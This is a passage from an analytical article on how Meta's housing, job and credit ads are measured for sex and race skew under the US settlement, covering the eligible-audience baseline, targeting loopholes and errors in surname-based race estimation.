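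Both ratios are plausible baselines. The realized ratio better describes the chances Meta had to show the ad, while the thirty-day ratio is steadier and closer to the information available to the system at the time. But a variance figure for an ad that ran only briefly means little unless we know which baseline it uses.

### Sex and estimated race, and sometimes age

The settlement applies this measurement to only two traits, sex and race/ethnicity. Meta uses the sex people report on their profiles. It doesn't ask about race or ethnicity, so it uses estimates based on surname and place of residence.

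Meta's 2023 paper repeatedly lists age, along with gender and estimated race, among the variables the corrective system balances. It treats age as a variable with two values, so the same formula applies. But the agreement with the government doesn't mention age, and the joint letter to the court sets no target for it. In describing the system Meta deployed for housing ads, Timmaraju and colleagues likewise say the fairness requirements cover gender and race.

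The settlement's variance covers sex and race but doesn't directly measure the Fair Housing Act's other protected traits, although the Hispanic category overlaps with national origin. Meta argues that widely used methods exist for estimating race in the US but not for most other traits, and that collecting such data directly would raise privacy problems. This concern is reasonable, but leaving the other traits unmeasured creates a large gap. If Meta's system showed the landlord's ad for a two-bedroom apartment mainly to people without children, the ad could still have a variance of zero for both sex and race.

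## Why can the eligible audience serve as a baseline, and what do the targeting limits add?

The variance formula works with any reference population. The Justice Department and Meta could have compared each housing ad's audience with the population of the United States, or with the renters in the advertiser's city. The case for using the eligible audience instead runs roughly as follows:

1. The eligible ratio already reflects where the advertiser's audience lives, which of those people use the platform and how much they use it. The platform's delivery of the ad decides none of these things.
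2. If the ad's delivery ratio differs from its eligible ratio, the difference therefore arose in delivery.
3. The platform can calculate the eligible ratio for every ad, while the ad is running, without judging who is qualified for the home or the job.
4. The advertiser was entitled to choose the audience it chose.
5. So the platform should answer for the gap and try to close it.

The claims about measurement are mostly sound. But the formula does not account for whether the advertiser was entitled to target the audience it chose. For that, the argument depends on the limits on targeting.

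### What the baseline holds fixed

Most people in El Paso, Texas, are Hispanic, so a landlord who advertises there will reach mostly Hispanic users however the platform delivers her ad. Her ad would look badly skewed if its viewers were compared with the US population, which is only about a fifth Hispanic. To match the national figure, Meta would have to show the ad repeatedly to El Paso's few non-Hispanic users. Comparing the ad's viewers with its eligible audience avoids this problem because both groups come from the same place. Meta similarly notes that a state in the Southwest and a region in the Northeast have different populations, even though choosing between them is about as neutral as targeting can be.

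Membership of the platform matters too, as an experiment by Imana and colleagues happens to show. They uploaded lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, each with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They estimated that the eligible ratios for these perfectly balanced lists were 42% Black to 58% White, and 45% male to 55% female. Their explanation is that Meta could match some groups' details to user accounts more often than others'. Anyone who used the original list as the baseline would find a variance of 0.08 by race even if delivery were exactly proportional. (The estimate is an average of how Meta delivered ads while its corrective system was running, so it assumes that the system was hitting its target.)

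The same reasoning covers how much people use the apps, which is why the settlement weights users by the number of ads they saw.

Timmaraju and colleagues add that the eligible audience doesn't depend on Meta's ranking algorithms. This is true for the ad being measured, but Meta still has some influence over the weights, because its software picks the posts that keep people scrolling and Meta decides how many ads to put among them. If Meta began showing women more ads per hour, women's eligible ratio would rise, and the formula would use the new figure without correcting for the change. This is a minor worry for any single apartment ad, since Meta doesn't set the number of ads in a feed based on that ad.

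### Why it suits a platform

Meta needs a baseline for a very large number of ads, most of them from small advertisers who will never commission a study of their market. It can calculate the eligible ratio from information it already has: the advertiser's settings, its records of who saw which ads, and its data on sex and estimated race.

It can also use the figure while delivery can still be changed, because the corrective system checks each ad's delivery against the figure while the ad is running.

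A baseline of qualified people would be much harder to build, because Meta would have to decide who could do the job or afford the apartment from data that mostly don't show either. Census figures would be easier to get, and Meta could consult them while an ad was running, but using them would bring back the El Paso problem.

### The employer who targets only men

Suppose an employer can restrict a job ad to men, and does. Every member of the eligible audience is a man, so men's eligible ratio is 100% and women's is zero. Meta follows the employer's settings, and every impression goes to a man:

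variance = ½ × (|1 − 1| + |0 − 0|) = 0

The ad has excluded every woman on the platform and received a perfect score.

Now suppose Meta removes the gender setting, and the employer's audience splits evenly between men and women. If every impression still goes to men, the result is very different:

variance = ½ × (|1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5|) = 0.5

Women are no better off, since none of them sees the ad in either case. But in the second case the exclusion happens after the baseline is set, so the formula measures it.

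There are intermediate cases as well. When all of an ad's impressions go to men, its variance equals women's share of the baseline, so the score improves as the audience becomes more male:

| Men's eligible ratio | Variance if every impression goes to men |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 |

Under the settlement's thresholds of 10% and 5%, an employer whose eligible audience was 95% male could reach no women and still meet the stricter threshold. Removing the gender setting at least stops an employer from creating an all-male audience with one click, but it doesn't prevent a 95% male audience if the employer can create one another way.

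Employers have run job ads targeted only to men. Uber's ran in more than a dozen cities, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Is Letting Job Advertisers Target Only Men*. On behalf of a class of millions of women, the ACLU and its partners filed charges over such ads against Facebook and ten other employers. They filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. If Facebook followed the advertisers' settings, all of those ads would have had a variance of zero by sex.

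The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022) alleges that Facebook also approved men-only and women-only ads for housing in January and February 2018. HUD's investigators tested the tool and excluded women from a proposed housing ad by selecting "men". Facebook did not warn them that such an ad would break the law or its own policies. The complaint treats this targeting as a separate violation from ad delivery, because the targeting tools let advertisers "categorically exclude protected groups from even being considered eligible".

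Without limits on targeting, a variance target would also create a bad incentive. A platform could meet it by encouraging every landlord to target only one sex. If half of them chose men and half chose women, every ad could have a variance of zero, and coverage would be 100%.

### When the platform picks the audience

The platform's own tools can also distort the baseline. According to the complaint, tests of Facebook's Lookalike tool with an all-male source list produced an audience that was 99% male. The Special Ad Audience tool that replaced it was supposed to ignore gender, but with the same kind of source list its audience was still more than 95% male.

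If Meta counts the people that a tool like Special Ad Audiences selects as the eligible audience, one of its algorithms sets the baseline for measuring another. An ad that reached men and women in the same proportions as the tool's 95% male audience would have a variance of zero, even though the advertiser never chose most of those people individually. The ban on Special Ad Audiences prevented this, which the ban on gender targeting couldn't do.

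Audience expansion, which Meta now supports for these ads, raises the problem again in a milder form. The settlement defines eligible users as those who fit the options "selected by an advertiser", but it doesn't specify how to treat people whom Meta's software adds because they seem likely to respond. If they are counted, Meta partly determines the baseline. If they are left out, some people who saw the ad will be classed as ineligible to see it.

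### Meta's justification, and the government's agreement

Meta bases its defense of the baseline on the targeting limits. Its 2023 paper lists the main restrictions on housing, job and credit ads, then concludes that "given these restrictions" the mix of people in the eligible audience is "a reasonable foundation" for judging delivery. Timmaraju and colleagues make the same argument and add a commercial one, that ads should stay reasonably relevant after Meta corrects their delivery because the baseline still reflects the advertiser's preferences.

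The argument therefore doesn't carry over to ads without the limits, because the gap between the eligible audience and the people who see the ad no longer isolates what the platform did. In *Meta's per-creative audiences force ad sets to stay open to all genders*, Rijo (2026) describes the creative audience pairing that Meta introduced in October 2026 and reports Meta's example of a fashion retailer that matches pictures of women's sweaters to women. The retailer has to leave the overall audience open to all genders, and Meta hasn't explained how the pairing affects delivery. If the picture then goes mostly to women, anyone comparing its viewers with the overall audience would attribute to Meta's delivery a skew that the retailer asked for. If an advertiser instead limits the audience to men, the baseline already reflects that choice, so the comparison doesn't reveal it.

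Meta also says that it "agreed with the US government" that the people eligible to see an ad are "the right baseline", and the settlement confirms this. The U.S. Department of Justice and Meta settled before any testimony, and the court found the agreement fair, reasonable and in the public interest without deciding any disputed question of fact or law about Meta's ads. The baseline is therefore a standard agreed for one case. This is useful evidence that the government found it workable, but not a ruling that it is the correct way to measure discrimination. Meta also left the question open, saying in *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) that it expected "important discussions" about how to select and measure baselines.

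In the complaint it filed alongside the June 2022 settlement, the government argued that the 2019 limits had not stopped discriminatory targeting and that Facebook could easily reverse them. It alleged that in April 2021 advertisers could still target credit ads with options that Facebook had claimed to prohibit, and that Facebook had no effective way to make sure it identified housing ads. If all of that was right, the condition that makes the baseline reasonable did not yet hold.

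The settlement's terms on targeting and on identifying housing ads seem intended to make this condition hold. The agreement has expired, so the condition now depends on Meta's own policy and on the general law.

### What removing the options proves

A landlord who uses Meta's restricted form can't select "men" as her audience, because the form no longer offers that choice. Her audience may still be unbalanced or unfair.

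An audience can be unbalanced even if the advertiser chose no suspicious setting. ProPublica's *Facebook Ads Can Still Discriminate Against Women and Older Workers* reports that, after the 2019 settlement, the permitted options could still produce audiences that tilted towards men or younger workers. Similarly, the complaint alleges that Facebook employees had already acknowledged in 2018 that removing protected traits from an algorithm's inputs would not be enough, because the algorithm would still skew delivery along the same lines.

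Balance isn't the same as fairness, either. The El Paso landlord's audience is mostly Hispanic, and nothing is wrong with it. An employer could upload a list that has equal numbers of men and women but is still quite unfair, because it leaves out everyone known to have young children.

Timmaraju and colleagues connect the baseline to two standard definitions of fairness, and the connection shows how much depends on trusting the advertiser. Equal opportunity, in the technical sense, requires that qualified people have the same chance of a good outcome whatever group they belong to. Demographic parity requires equal rates across groups without asking who is qualified. If we treat the advertiser's targeting as a test of who qualifies to see the ad, then matching the baseline roughly satisfies equal opportunity. If targeting is only a rough sketch of who might be interested, it satisfies demographic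 parity instead. (The match is rough partly because the settlement's weights equalize chances per ad slot, not per person.)

Under the first interpretation, an employer who targets only men has declared every woman unqualified, and the baseline is calculated as if that were true. The platform doesn't have to judge who is qualified, but only because it adopts whatever judgment the advertiser made.

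The targeting limits still make it fair to presume that an advertiser was entitled to its audience, though evidence about a particular audience could overturn that presumption. Without the limits, the claim would be plainly false for some ads.

### A gap without a cause

Even with a perfectly fair audience, a gap only locates the problem in delivery. It doesn't explain it. Suppose five apartment ads each have an eligible ratio of 50% for men and a delivery ratio of 60%, so that each has a variance of 0.10. The gaps could have quite different causes:

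| Cause of the gap | Fix that would address the cause |
|---|---|
| The model wrongly predicts that women won't click | Correct the model |
| Women really do click less on this ad | None, unless equal delivery is a goal in itself |
| A clothing shop outbids the landlord for women | Bid more to reach women |
| A football final brings more men online | Run the ad for longer |
| Chance | Show the ad more times |

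Meta designed its corrective system to treat all five causes alike. The system is meant to minimize variance "no matter the cause", always by changing the ad's chances of winning auctions. Meta says that competition, spikes in traffic and random noise are as likely to produce a gap as demographic patterns are, and that it's hard to tell which one was responsible.

The causes are hard to separate because they interact. Suppose the landlord bids $1.00 per click and her ad has a quality score of 0.01. The model predicts that a certain woman has a 2% chance of clicking, but the true chance is 3%. The ad scores 0.03 and loses to a rival ad that scores 0.035. With the right prediction, it would have scored 0.04 and won. It also would have won without the rival ad, so there is no single correct way to decide how much of the loss was due to the prediction error.

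There are other good reasons to ignore the causes of a gap in delivery. A woman who never sees an apartment ad misses the same apartment whether the system wrongly predicted she wouldn't be interested or a clothing shop outbid the ad's buyer. A rule that excused some causes would also be easy to exploit, because Meta holds the auction records and could attribute a gap to rival bids that nobody outside the company can check.

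The main limitation of this measure is that it can't establish fault. When the Justice Department (2023) announced the targets for Meta's system, it said its complaint had alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms "introduce bias" and that this results in the variance. Timmaraju and colleagues say only that a sizeable variance "might indicate" unintentional unfairness in the ranking system. Their wording fits the measure better, because a ten-point gap describes who saw the ad and could arise even if no algorithm had used anyone's sex or race.

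Ignoring causes can also leave a faulty model in place. Meta compares its system to an employer that measures the diversity of its workforce, changes how it recruits, and measures again until the numbers improve. This is sensible, but a good employer would also check whether its interviewers were marking women down. If they were, recruiting more female applicants might fix the totals without making the interviews fair.

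Worse, two causes can cancel out. If a model underestimates women's interest in an apartment, but few other advertisers are bidding for women that week, the ad's audience could match its baseline exactly. The variance would be zero even though the model's estimate was wrong, and the error would remain when the other advertisers returned.

Researchers can separate some of the causes by running paired ads, as Imana and two of his co-authors did in earlier work on job and education ads. They targeted ads for different opportunities at the same audience at the same time. The users online and the competition from other advertisers were then much the same for both ads, so a difference in who saw them pointed to how the platform treated the ads themselves. But this method requires paying for a second, comparable ad, and it compares the ads only with each other. If both were skewed toward men to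 the same degree, the pair would show no difference, while a comparison with the eligible audience would reveal the skew in each.

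## How much imbalance can still enter the eligible audience?

Suppose a property company operates in a city that is half Black and half White. To advertise its apartments, it uploads a list of 10,000 former tenants, of whom 80% happen to be White. If Meta finds an account for everyone on the list, and they all use the apps equally, the eligible ratio is also 80% White. Meta then delivers the ad in exactly those proportions:

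| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| City | 50% | 50% |
| Eligible ratio | 80% | 20% |
| Delivery ratio | 80% | 20% |

variance against the eligible audience = ½ × (|0.80 − 0.80| + |0.20 − 0.20|) = 0

same formula against the city = ½ × (|0.80 − 0.50| + |0.20 − 0.50|) = 0.30

The ad's audience is 30 points away from the city's mix, but its variance is zero because delivery matches that audience. If delivery moved closer to the city's mix, to 65% White, the variance would rise to 0.15 and Meta's corrective system would adjust delivery to bring it back towards 80%. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova (2023), in *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook*, name this as a limitation of the system, because its goal is to match the make-up of the advertiser's audience.

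Customer lists are still allowed, and they are only one way to get this result.

### Measuring the audience itself

To detect an unbalanced audience, we have to compare it with some wider group. Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, proposed the "relevant audience", meaning everyone on the platform who would find the ad useful and might respond to it. Their measure, the representation ratio, is:

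representation ratio of a group = share of the group's relevant members whom the advertiser targets ÷ share of all other relevant users whom the advertiser targets

If the city in the example has 100,000 White and 100,000 Black users, the company's list includes 8% of the White users and 2% of the Black users. The representation ratio for White users is 4, meaning they are four times as likely as Black users to be in the audience.

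Speicher and colleagues suggest treating a ratio above 1.25 or below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. They borrowed these thresholds from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law. Under that rule, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's.

The measure depends on who counts as relevant, which is hard to establish. An audience of men is reasonable for an ad for men's clothes, but not for a well-paid job. In their tests, Speicher and colleagues assumed that the relevant audience had the same mix as the general population. This makes the ratio easy to calculate, but leaves open how much of an imbalance reflects real differences in who would want the ad.

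### Moving the pin

The Ohio landlord has to include everything within 15 miles of any place she selects, but Meta's rules don't require her to select the apartment's own address. If she drops the pin 20 miles north of the building, the resulting circle shares only about 22% of its area with one centered on the building. In a region where most White residents live in the north and most Black residents live in the south, this replaces a mixed audience with a mostly White one. Meta's ban on excluding places doesn't prevent this, because the ad runs only in the areas around the places she selects.

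The minimum radius works best where Black and White neighborhoods lie a few miles apart, because a 15-mile circle covers both. It does much less where the divide separates two sides of a large metropolitan area, or a city from the countryside around it. A national lender has even more freedom than the landlord, since it can select twenty prosperous towns and leave out the rest of the country. The main outside studies of Facebook's targeting tools tested other settings, so they don't estimate how much imbalance the radius leaves in real cities.

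### Interests, alone and in pairs

Interests are easier to study because Facebook shows advertisers an estimate of how many users fit the ad's targeting settings. Researchers can change one setting at a time and compare the estimates without running an ad.

Speicher and colleagues published their results in February 2018, before Facebook restricted housing, job and credit ads. They uploaded lists of North Carolina voters of a single race, then checked how many people on each list had a given interest. Black voters were 4.9 times as likely as other voters to have an interest in online games, and White voters were 2.3 times as likely to have one in hiking. Facebook's "African American affinity" option, which had caused the original scandal, had a ratio of 7.1 for Black voters, and an option for people with very liberal politics had a ratio of 6.4.

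Advertisers could also search hundreds of thousands of more specific interests. For example, women made up 90% of the audience interested in the magazine *Marie Claire*, compared with 54% of Facebook's US users.

Many of these options have since disappeared. According to the timeline in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), Facebook removed its multicultural affinity options in August 2020. In January 2022 it removed options referring to causes, organizations or public figures connected with race, religion, politics, health or sexual orientation, and it removed more options in March 2024. Advertisers of housing, jobs and credit can also use only approved interests. But a test based on the names of interests would allow both "hiking" and "online games".

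Venkatadri and Mislove (2020), in *On the Potential for Discrimination via Composition*, tested the restricted form that Facebook built after the 2019 settlement. They collected 393 targeting options from it and estimated the US audience for each. The form had no sex or age setting, so they entered the same options in Facebook's ordinary form and counted each audience by sex and age there.

Some options on the restricted list were quite unbalanced even when used alone. A tenth of them had a representation ratio for men of at least 1.84, and another tenth had a ratio of 0.5 or less, which means that women were at least twice as likely as men to be included. The restricted list was shorter than the ordinary one, but its most male-heavy options were more skewed toward men. The top tenth on the ordinary list began at a ratio of only 1.45.

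Combining options made the imbalance much worse. Here is one of their examples, with the ratios converted into shares of an audience drawn from equal numbers of men and women:

| Interest | Representation ratio for men | Men's share of the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2.18 | 69% |
| Electrical engineering | 3.71 | 79% |
| Both | 12.43 | 93% |

If the two interests had been unrelated within each sex, the ratio for the pair would have been about 8, the product of the separate ratios. The actual ratio was higher because, among people interested in electrical engineering, men were about 3.4 times as likely as women to be interested in cars, compared with 2.2 times among users in general.

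An employer that chose both interests could have an eligible ratio of 93% men, so its ad could reach no women and still pass the looser of the settlement's two thresholds. Adding a third interest could skew the audience further. Among the most male-heavy combinations of three that Venkatadri and Mislove found, a tenth had ratios of 19.77 or more, equivalent to an audience at least 95% male.

Removing the most skewed targeting options would help, but not enough. When Venkatadri and Mislove removed the most male-heavy tenth of the options, the most unbalanced pair of those remaining still had a ratio of 5.23, or about 84% men. They therefore recommend that platforms check the audience each combination produces and review advertisers who repeatedly choose skewed audiences.

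An employer can end up with such an audience without bad intentions. When Venkatadri and Mislove paired targeting options at random, the pairs were on average modestly more unbalanced than single options, particularly against users aged 18 to 24. An engineering firm, for example, might sensibly choose several technical interests without seeing how few women remain in the audience.

Combinations are less useful to a local landlord because they shrink the audience so much. The typical unbalanced pair on the restricted form included about 570,000 women, or 0.47% of the women on Facebook in the US. At that rate, a pair would include fewer than 1,000 of the 200,000 women in a local audience. A national employer would still have a large audience, and it can run ads to several pairs at once. The ten most female-heavy pairs together included 6.1 million women.

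The figures are six years old, and some of the 393 options probably no longer exist. But Meta still offers approved interests, and its published rules for these ads don't ban combining them.

### Customer lists, balanced and unbalanced

Speicher and colleagues also tested Custom Audiences, a tool Meta has left almost unchanged. They took random samples of 10,000 North Carolina voters, each from a single group, such as women, and uploaded the voters' names, phone numbers and locations, but not their sex. Facebook matched 7,000 of the women on one list to active accounts, and its own records classed 91% of those users as women.

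The voter records were free to download, so an advertiser could do this without having any customers. At the time, eight states' voter records included race. An advertiser can also use such a list to exclude people. If 100,000 men and 100,000 women fit a job ad's settings, and the employer excludes a list that matches 60,000 of the women, women's share of the audience falls from 50% to 29%.

Even an advertiser who uploads a perfectly balanced list may not get a balanced audience, because Meta can't match everyone on it to an account. This is how Imana and colleagues explained why their evenly split voter lists had produced uneven delivery. To test the explanation, they uploaded each group separately, asked Meta how many users it had matched, and took the midpoint of the range that Meta gave:

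| Group | Share of the uploaded list | Share after matching | Average share of impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50% | 43% | 42% |
| White | 50% | 57% | 58% |
| Men | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| Women | 50% | 55% | 55% |

The impressions come from ads that ran with Meta's corrective system switched on. They follow the matched shares almost exactly, so matching seems to account for nearly all of the imbalance. (The matched shares count people and the eligible ratio counts impressions, so the close fit also suggests that the groups used Meta's apps about equally. The midpoints are too rough to be sure.)

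White voters were about a third more likely than Black voters to match. To get equal numbers of each, an advertiser would have had to upload a list that was 57% Black. Few would know to do this, since Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people in their audience.

An advertiser also could not rely on a fixed correction. In the 2018 study, Facebook matched 68% of White voters and 63% of Black voters. At those rates, a list with equal numbers of White and Black voters would produce an audience that was 52% White. The two studies counted matches differently, but the rates clearly depend on more than race. They also varied with age in the 2018 study, where Facebook matched 71% of voters aged 18 to 34 but only 57% of those over 55.

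### When software finds the audience

For about three years, advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could use Facebook's Special Ad Audience tool to find users similar to those on a customer list. The tool did not use age, gender, ZIP code, religious or political views, relationship status or school to find them. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether leaving out these inputs made the audiences more balanced than those from the ordinary Lookalike tool.

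They built source lists of 10,000 New York voters with different proportions of men and women, gave each list to both tools, and ran the same plain ad for Google's search page to the resulting audiences. When everyone on the list was a woman, women received 96.1% of the ad's delivery with the Lookalike audience and 91.2% with the Special Ad Audience. The two tools also gave similar results by age. When everyone on the list was aged 18 to 24, the average age in the ad's delivery was about 22 with both tools.

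Facebook doesn't report delivery by race, so for that test Sapiezynski and colleagues measured how much each audience overlapped with large lists of Black and White voters in North Carolina. The Special Ad Audience built from Black voters included 62% of the Black list and 12% of the White list. The one built from White voters included 36% of the White list and 10% of the Black list. This evidence is weaker, because most people in these audiences were on neither list and their race is unknown.

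They then simulated an employer, Facebook itself, looking for people similar to its current staff. They generated more than 12 million possible @fb.com addresses, and Facebook matched about 11,000 of them to accounts. They built a Special Ad Audience from those users and, for comparison, another from random US phone numbers. They ran the same job ad to both audiences at the same time with the same budget. Men made up 88% of the delivery to the first audience and 54% to the second.

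Because the ads were identical, most of that 34-point difference must have come from who was in each audience. Comparing each ad with its own eligible audience would therefore miss most of it. In another of the paper's tests, several job ads went to the random-number audience. Men's share of delivery was 66% for jobs in artificial intelligence and 28% for supermarket jobs. The audience was the same, so that gap arose in delivery, where variance can measure it.

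When Meta withdrew the tool, it stopped letting advertisers create these audiences in its ad manager on August 25, 2022, and planned to start pausing ads that still used them on October 12, according to Cormican. Meta later said it had been concerned that advertisers might use the tool to get around its protections. But the experiment's results would be worrying even if every advertiser were honest, because the tool reproduced the imbalance in whatever list it received.

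### What if targeting is only a suggestion?

Meta now offers these advertisers a different kind of automation, Advantage+ Audience. According to Jon Loomer's guide for advertisers, *Special Ad Categories and Algorithmic Targeting*, the feature was originally unavailable for housing, job and credit ads, but this has changed. An older Meta page for developers still lists these categories as not supporting automation, but the company's May 2026 rules list Advantage+ Audience as supported. Meta changed the default setting for these ads in July 2026, after a similar change for other ads in May 2025, which Mahon (2025) explained in *Marketing API*.

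The tool treats chosen interests mostly as suggestions, so people without those interests may also see the ad. For ordinary ads, an advertiser can suggest ages 25 to 35 while the formal limits stay at 18 and 65. For job ads, the ban on choosing an age range should rule this out.

Meta tells developers in *Advantage Targeting*, updated in June 2026, that expanding an individual targeting option doesn't change the advertiser's location, age, gender or exclusion settings. A landlord's choice of area therefore still shapes her audience, as does any customer list she excludes.

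It is less clear who is eligible when the advertiser only suggests an interest. Suppose 200,000 users live in the area an employer has selected, half of them men. The employer suggests interests whose audience is 90% male, and Meta's software looks beyond that group, so that 70% of the ad's impressions go to men. The result depends on which people Meta counts:

| Who counts as eligible | Men's eligible ratio | Variance | Underrepresented group |
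|---|---|---|---|
| People with the suggested interests | 90% | 0.20 | Men |
| Everyone in the selected area | 50% | 0.20 | Women |

The variance is the same, but the corrective system would move the ad towards men in the first case and towards women in the second.

As with expanded audiences, the settlement's definition leaves open which group to count. Counting everyone in the area makes more sense, because a suggestion doesn't limit who may see the ad. It would also make unbalanced interests much less harmful, since they could no longer skew the baseline. But the employer's suggestion might then cause part of a gap, so the gap would no longer reflect only Meta's choices. Meta's instructions to developers don't specify which group its measurements use.

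An employer can switch Advantage+ Audience off. The interests it chooses then limit the audience as they did before, unless it lets Meta expand them.

### Ads that escape the label

If an advertiser doesn't declare a job ad and Meta doesn't notice, neither the targeting limits nor the corrective system applies to it. Imana and colleagues report that the system runs only on ads that advertisers declare. In their experiments, they switched it on and off by running ordinary ads with and without a housing label.

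Sapiezynski and colleagues didn't try running housing ads without the label, because Meta looks for such ads and may reject them. Meta was less strict about unnecessary labels, and it let the researchers run their plain ad for Google's search page as a restricted one. That is sensible, since an unnecessary label only tightens the limits on the advertiser.

Some ads for important opportunities don't need a label. Imana and colleagues ran ads for two universities without one, although earlier research had found evidence of racial bias in the delivery of such ads. A university can still target its ads by age and gender.

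Finding the undeclared ads wouldn't fix the measurement. Suppose landlords declare 1,000 housing ads, of which 900 have a variance below the threshold, so coverage is 90%. Another 100 landlords don't declare their ads and target them only at men. If Meta later found those 100 ads and measured each against its own eligible audience, all of them would have a variance of zero by sex, and coverage would rise to 91%.

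## How accurately can the baseline be measured?

Every variance figure so far depends on the assumption that Meta knows which group each user belongs to. Profiles seem fairly accurate for users who state their sex. In Speicher and colleagues' test, Facebook's records agreed with the voter records for 91% of the women, and some of the other 9% had probably been matched to the wrong accounts.

Race is harder to measure. Guidehouse reports that Meta keeps no record of race in its user database, whether self-reported or inferred. Meta estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which is also commonly used to check lenders for discrimination.

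### From a surname and an address to a race

BISG starts with the racial mix of people who have a given surname, then adjusts it for where the person lives. Bayes' rule gives the formula:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

P(area | group) is the fraction of the group's national population that lives in the area. The formula assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

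Here is the calculation for one user, with invented numbers:

| Group | Share of people with this surname | Members living in this area, per 100,000 nationally | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 4 | 2.40 | 40% |
| African American | 30% | 11 | 3.30 | 55% |
| Hispanic | 4% | 3 | 0.12 | 2% |
| Other | 6% | 3 | 0.18 | 3% |

Going by surname alone, this user is twice as likely to be White as African American. The area reverses the order.

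Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability is above 50%, so it counts this user as African American. Of 100 users with the same surname and area, about 55 would be African American and 40 White, but Meta would count all 100 as African American. In a nearby area where the African American figure was 6 instead of 11, someone with the same surname would have a 53% probability of being White, and Meta would count all such users as White.

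Such errors can partly cancel out in a large audience, but they can still hide skew. Suppose an ad reaches all 40 White users in the first area and none of the 55 African American users. Meta would record 40 African American impressions. Adding up the probabilities instead of using a cutoff would reduce the error, but Meta would still record 22 (40 × 0.55).

Guidehouse accepted the 50% cutoff because published research and the financial industry commonly use 50% to 60%. In its test on simulated ads, raising the cutoff from 50% to 60% reduced the share of ads with a racial variance of 5% or less from 53.5% to 52.2%, but increased the share with a variance of 10% or less from 78.1% to 80.5%.

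When Guidehouse and Meta both applied the 50% cutoff to the same simulated users, their counts for each group agreed to within about 0.02%. This shows that Meta ran BISG correctly, but not that BISG puts people in the right groups, because both used the same method and would make the same mistakes.

### How wrong labels hide skew

In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) measured how often BISG is wrong by applying it to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race is on record. With a 50% cutoff, half of the people BISG labeled Black were not Black (47% were White and 3% belonged to other groups). About 18% of the people it labeled White were not White.

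They then modeled how these errors affect an outside audit. The auditor builds an audience with equal numbers of people labeled Black and White and runs two ads to it at the same time. The neutral ad reaches everyone at the same rate, R. The other reaches Black users at a rate of R × S and everyone else at R × (2 − S), so an S below 1 means the platform underserves Black users. The model assumes that the platform responds to people's actual race, or to behavior that closely tracks it, and not to the auditor's labels.

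In their main example the audience has 30,000 people, R is 6.5% and S is 0.87:

| | Auditor knows everyone's race | Auditor uses BISG labels |
|---|---|---|
| Black viewers of the skewed ad | 848 | 976 |
| White viewers of the skewed ad | 1,102 | 1,065 |
| Black share, skewed ad | 43.5% | 47.8% |
| Black share, neutral ad | 50% | 50% |
| Gap | 6.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

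When BISG is used to label people's race, the measured gap is about two-thirds smaller than the real one. Half of the people labeled Black aren't Black, so when the platform shows the ad to 13% fewer Black users and 13% more of everyone else, the two changes nearly cancel out in the count of viewers labeled Black. Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, labeling errors always make a real skew look smaller and never create one where none exists.

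Small audits are affected most. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, the auditor using BISG labels missed real skews with S between 0.74 and 0.92. At an S of 0.74, Black users see the ad 59% as often as White users. With 30,000 people, the range narrowed to 0.85 to 0.95, and raising the cutoff to 90% narrowed it further, to 0.92 to 0.95. But a higher cutoff leaves more people without a label, so the auditor has to start with a longer list.

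An auditor who knows the error rates can work backwards from the labeled counts. In the example, the two unknowns are R and S, and there are two counts to solve them with:

976 = 15,000 × R × [0.50 × S + 0.50 × (2 − S)]

1,065 = 15,000 × R × [0.14 × S + 0.86 × (2 − S)]

The first bracket equals 1 for any S, so R is about 6.5%. The second equation then gives an S of about 0.87. From R and S, the auditor can estimate that the skewed ad actually reached 544 Black viewers and 1,429 White viewers, and that the audience, which looked half Black, was a third Black. The corrected gap between the ads is about 5.5 percentage points, which is significant under the study's test.

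This correction needs error rates from a very similar audience, and Imana and colleagues have tested it only in simulations. They also acknowledge that it uses average error rates and ignores the variation around them. The correction is better for estimating the size of a skew than for proving that one exists, because it multiplies the measured gap by about 2.5, which also magnifies chance fluctuations, while the significance test treats the corrected counts as if the auditor had observed them directly. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that, with an audience of this size, an auditor would find statistically significant skew in a fair system about a quarter of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

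Meta's measurement doesn't use paired ads, and Imana and colleagues leave its accuracy to future research. But the same dilution should occur, because Meta labels the eligible audience and the ad's viewers in the same way. If the neutral ad in the example stands in for the eligible audience, the real variance is 0.055 and the measured variance is 0.022. The ad would narrowly fail the settlement's stricter 5% threshold on its real variance, but pass easily on the variance measured with BISG labels.

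BISG's errors could also exaggerate the racial skew. This could happen if Meta's system favored particular neighborhoods, because BISG uses a person's neighborhood to infer their race. Imana and colleagues cite research on Uber users in which inferred race overstated some disparities and understated others.

### Users whom the platform can't label

Google sorts the people who see its ads into male, female and unknown. Corpus and Koenecke studied the unknown users in their work with the state agency that advertised help for small businesses. They call these users "a significant portion" of the people on Google Search, but don't give a figure. Many are probably not logged in. Earlier research suggests that people without a label are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so those left out are not a random sample.

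The agency ran two campaigns for 31 weeks in 2024. One told Google to maximize clicks, and the other to maximize "conversions", meaning further clicks on useful links within the agency's site. In early 2025, Corpus and Koenecke replaced them for six weeks with campaigns aimed at one gender at a time and gave each gender half the budget. Google doesn't let advertisers target unknown users separately, so some campaigns combined them with men and others with women. Among impressions with a known gender, men's share was:

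| Campaign goal | Original campaign | One gender plus unknown users | One gender only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Conversions | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

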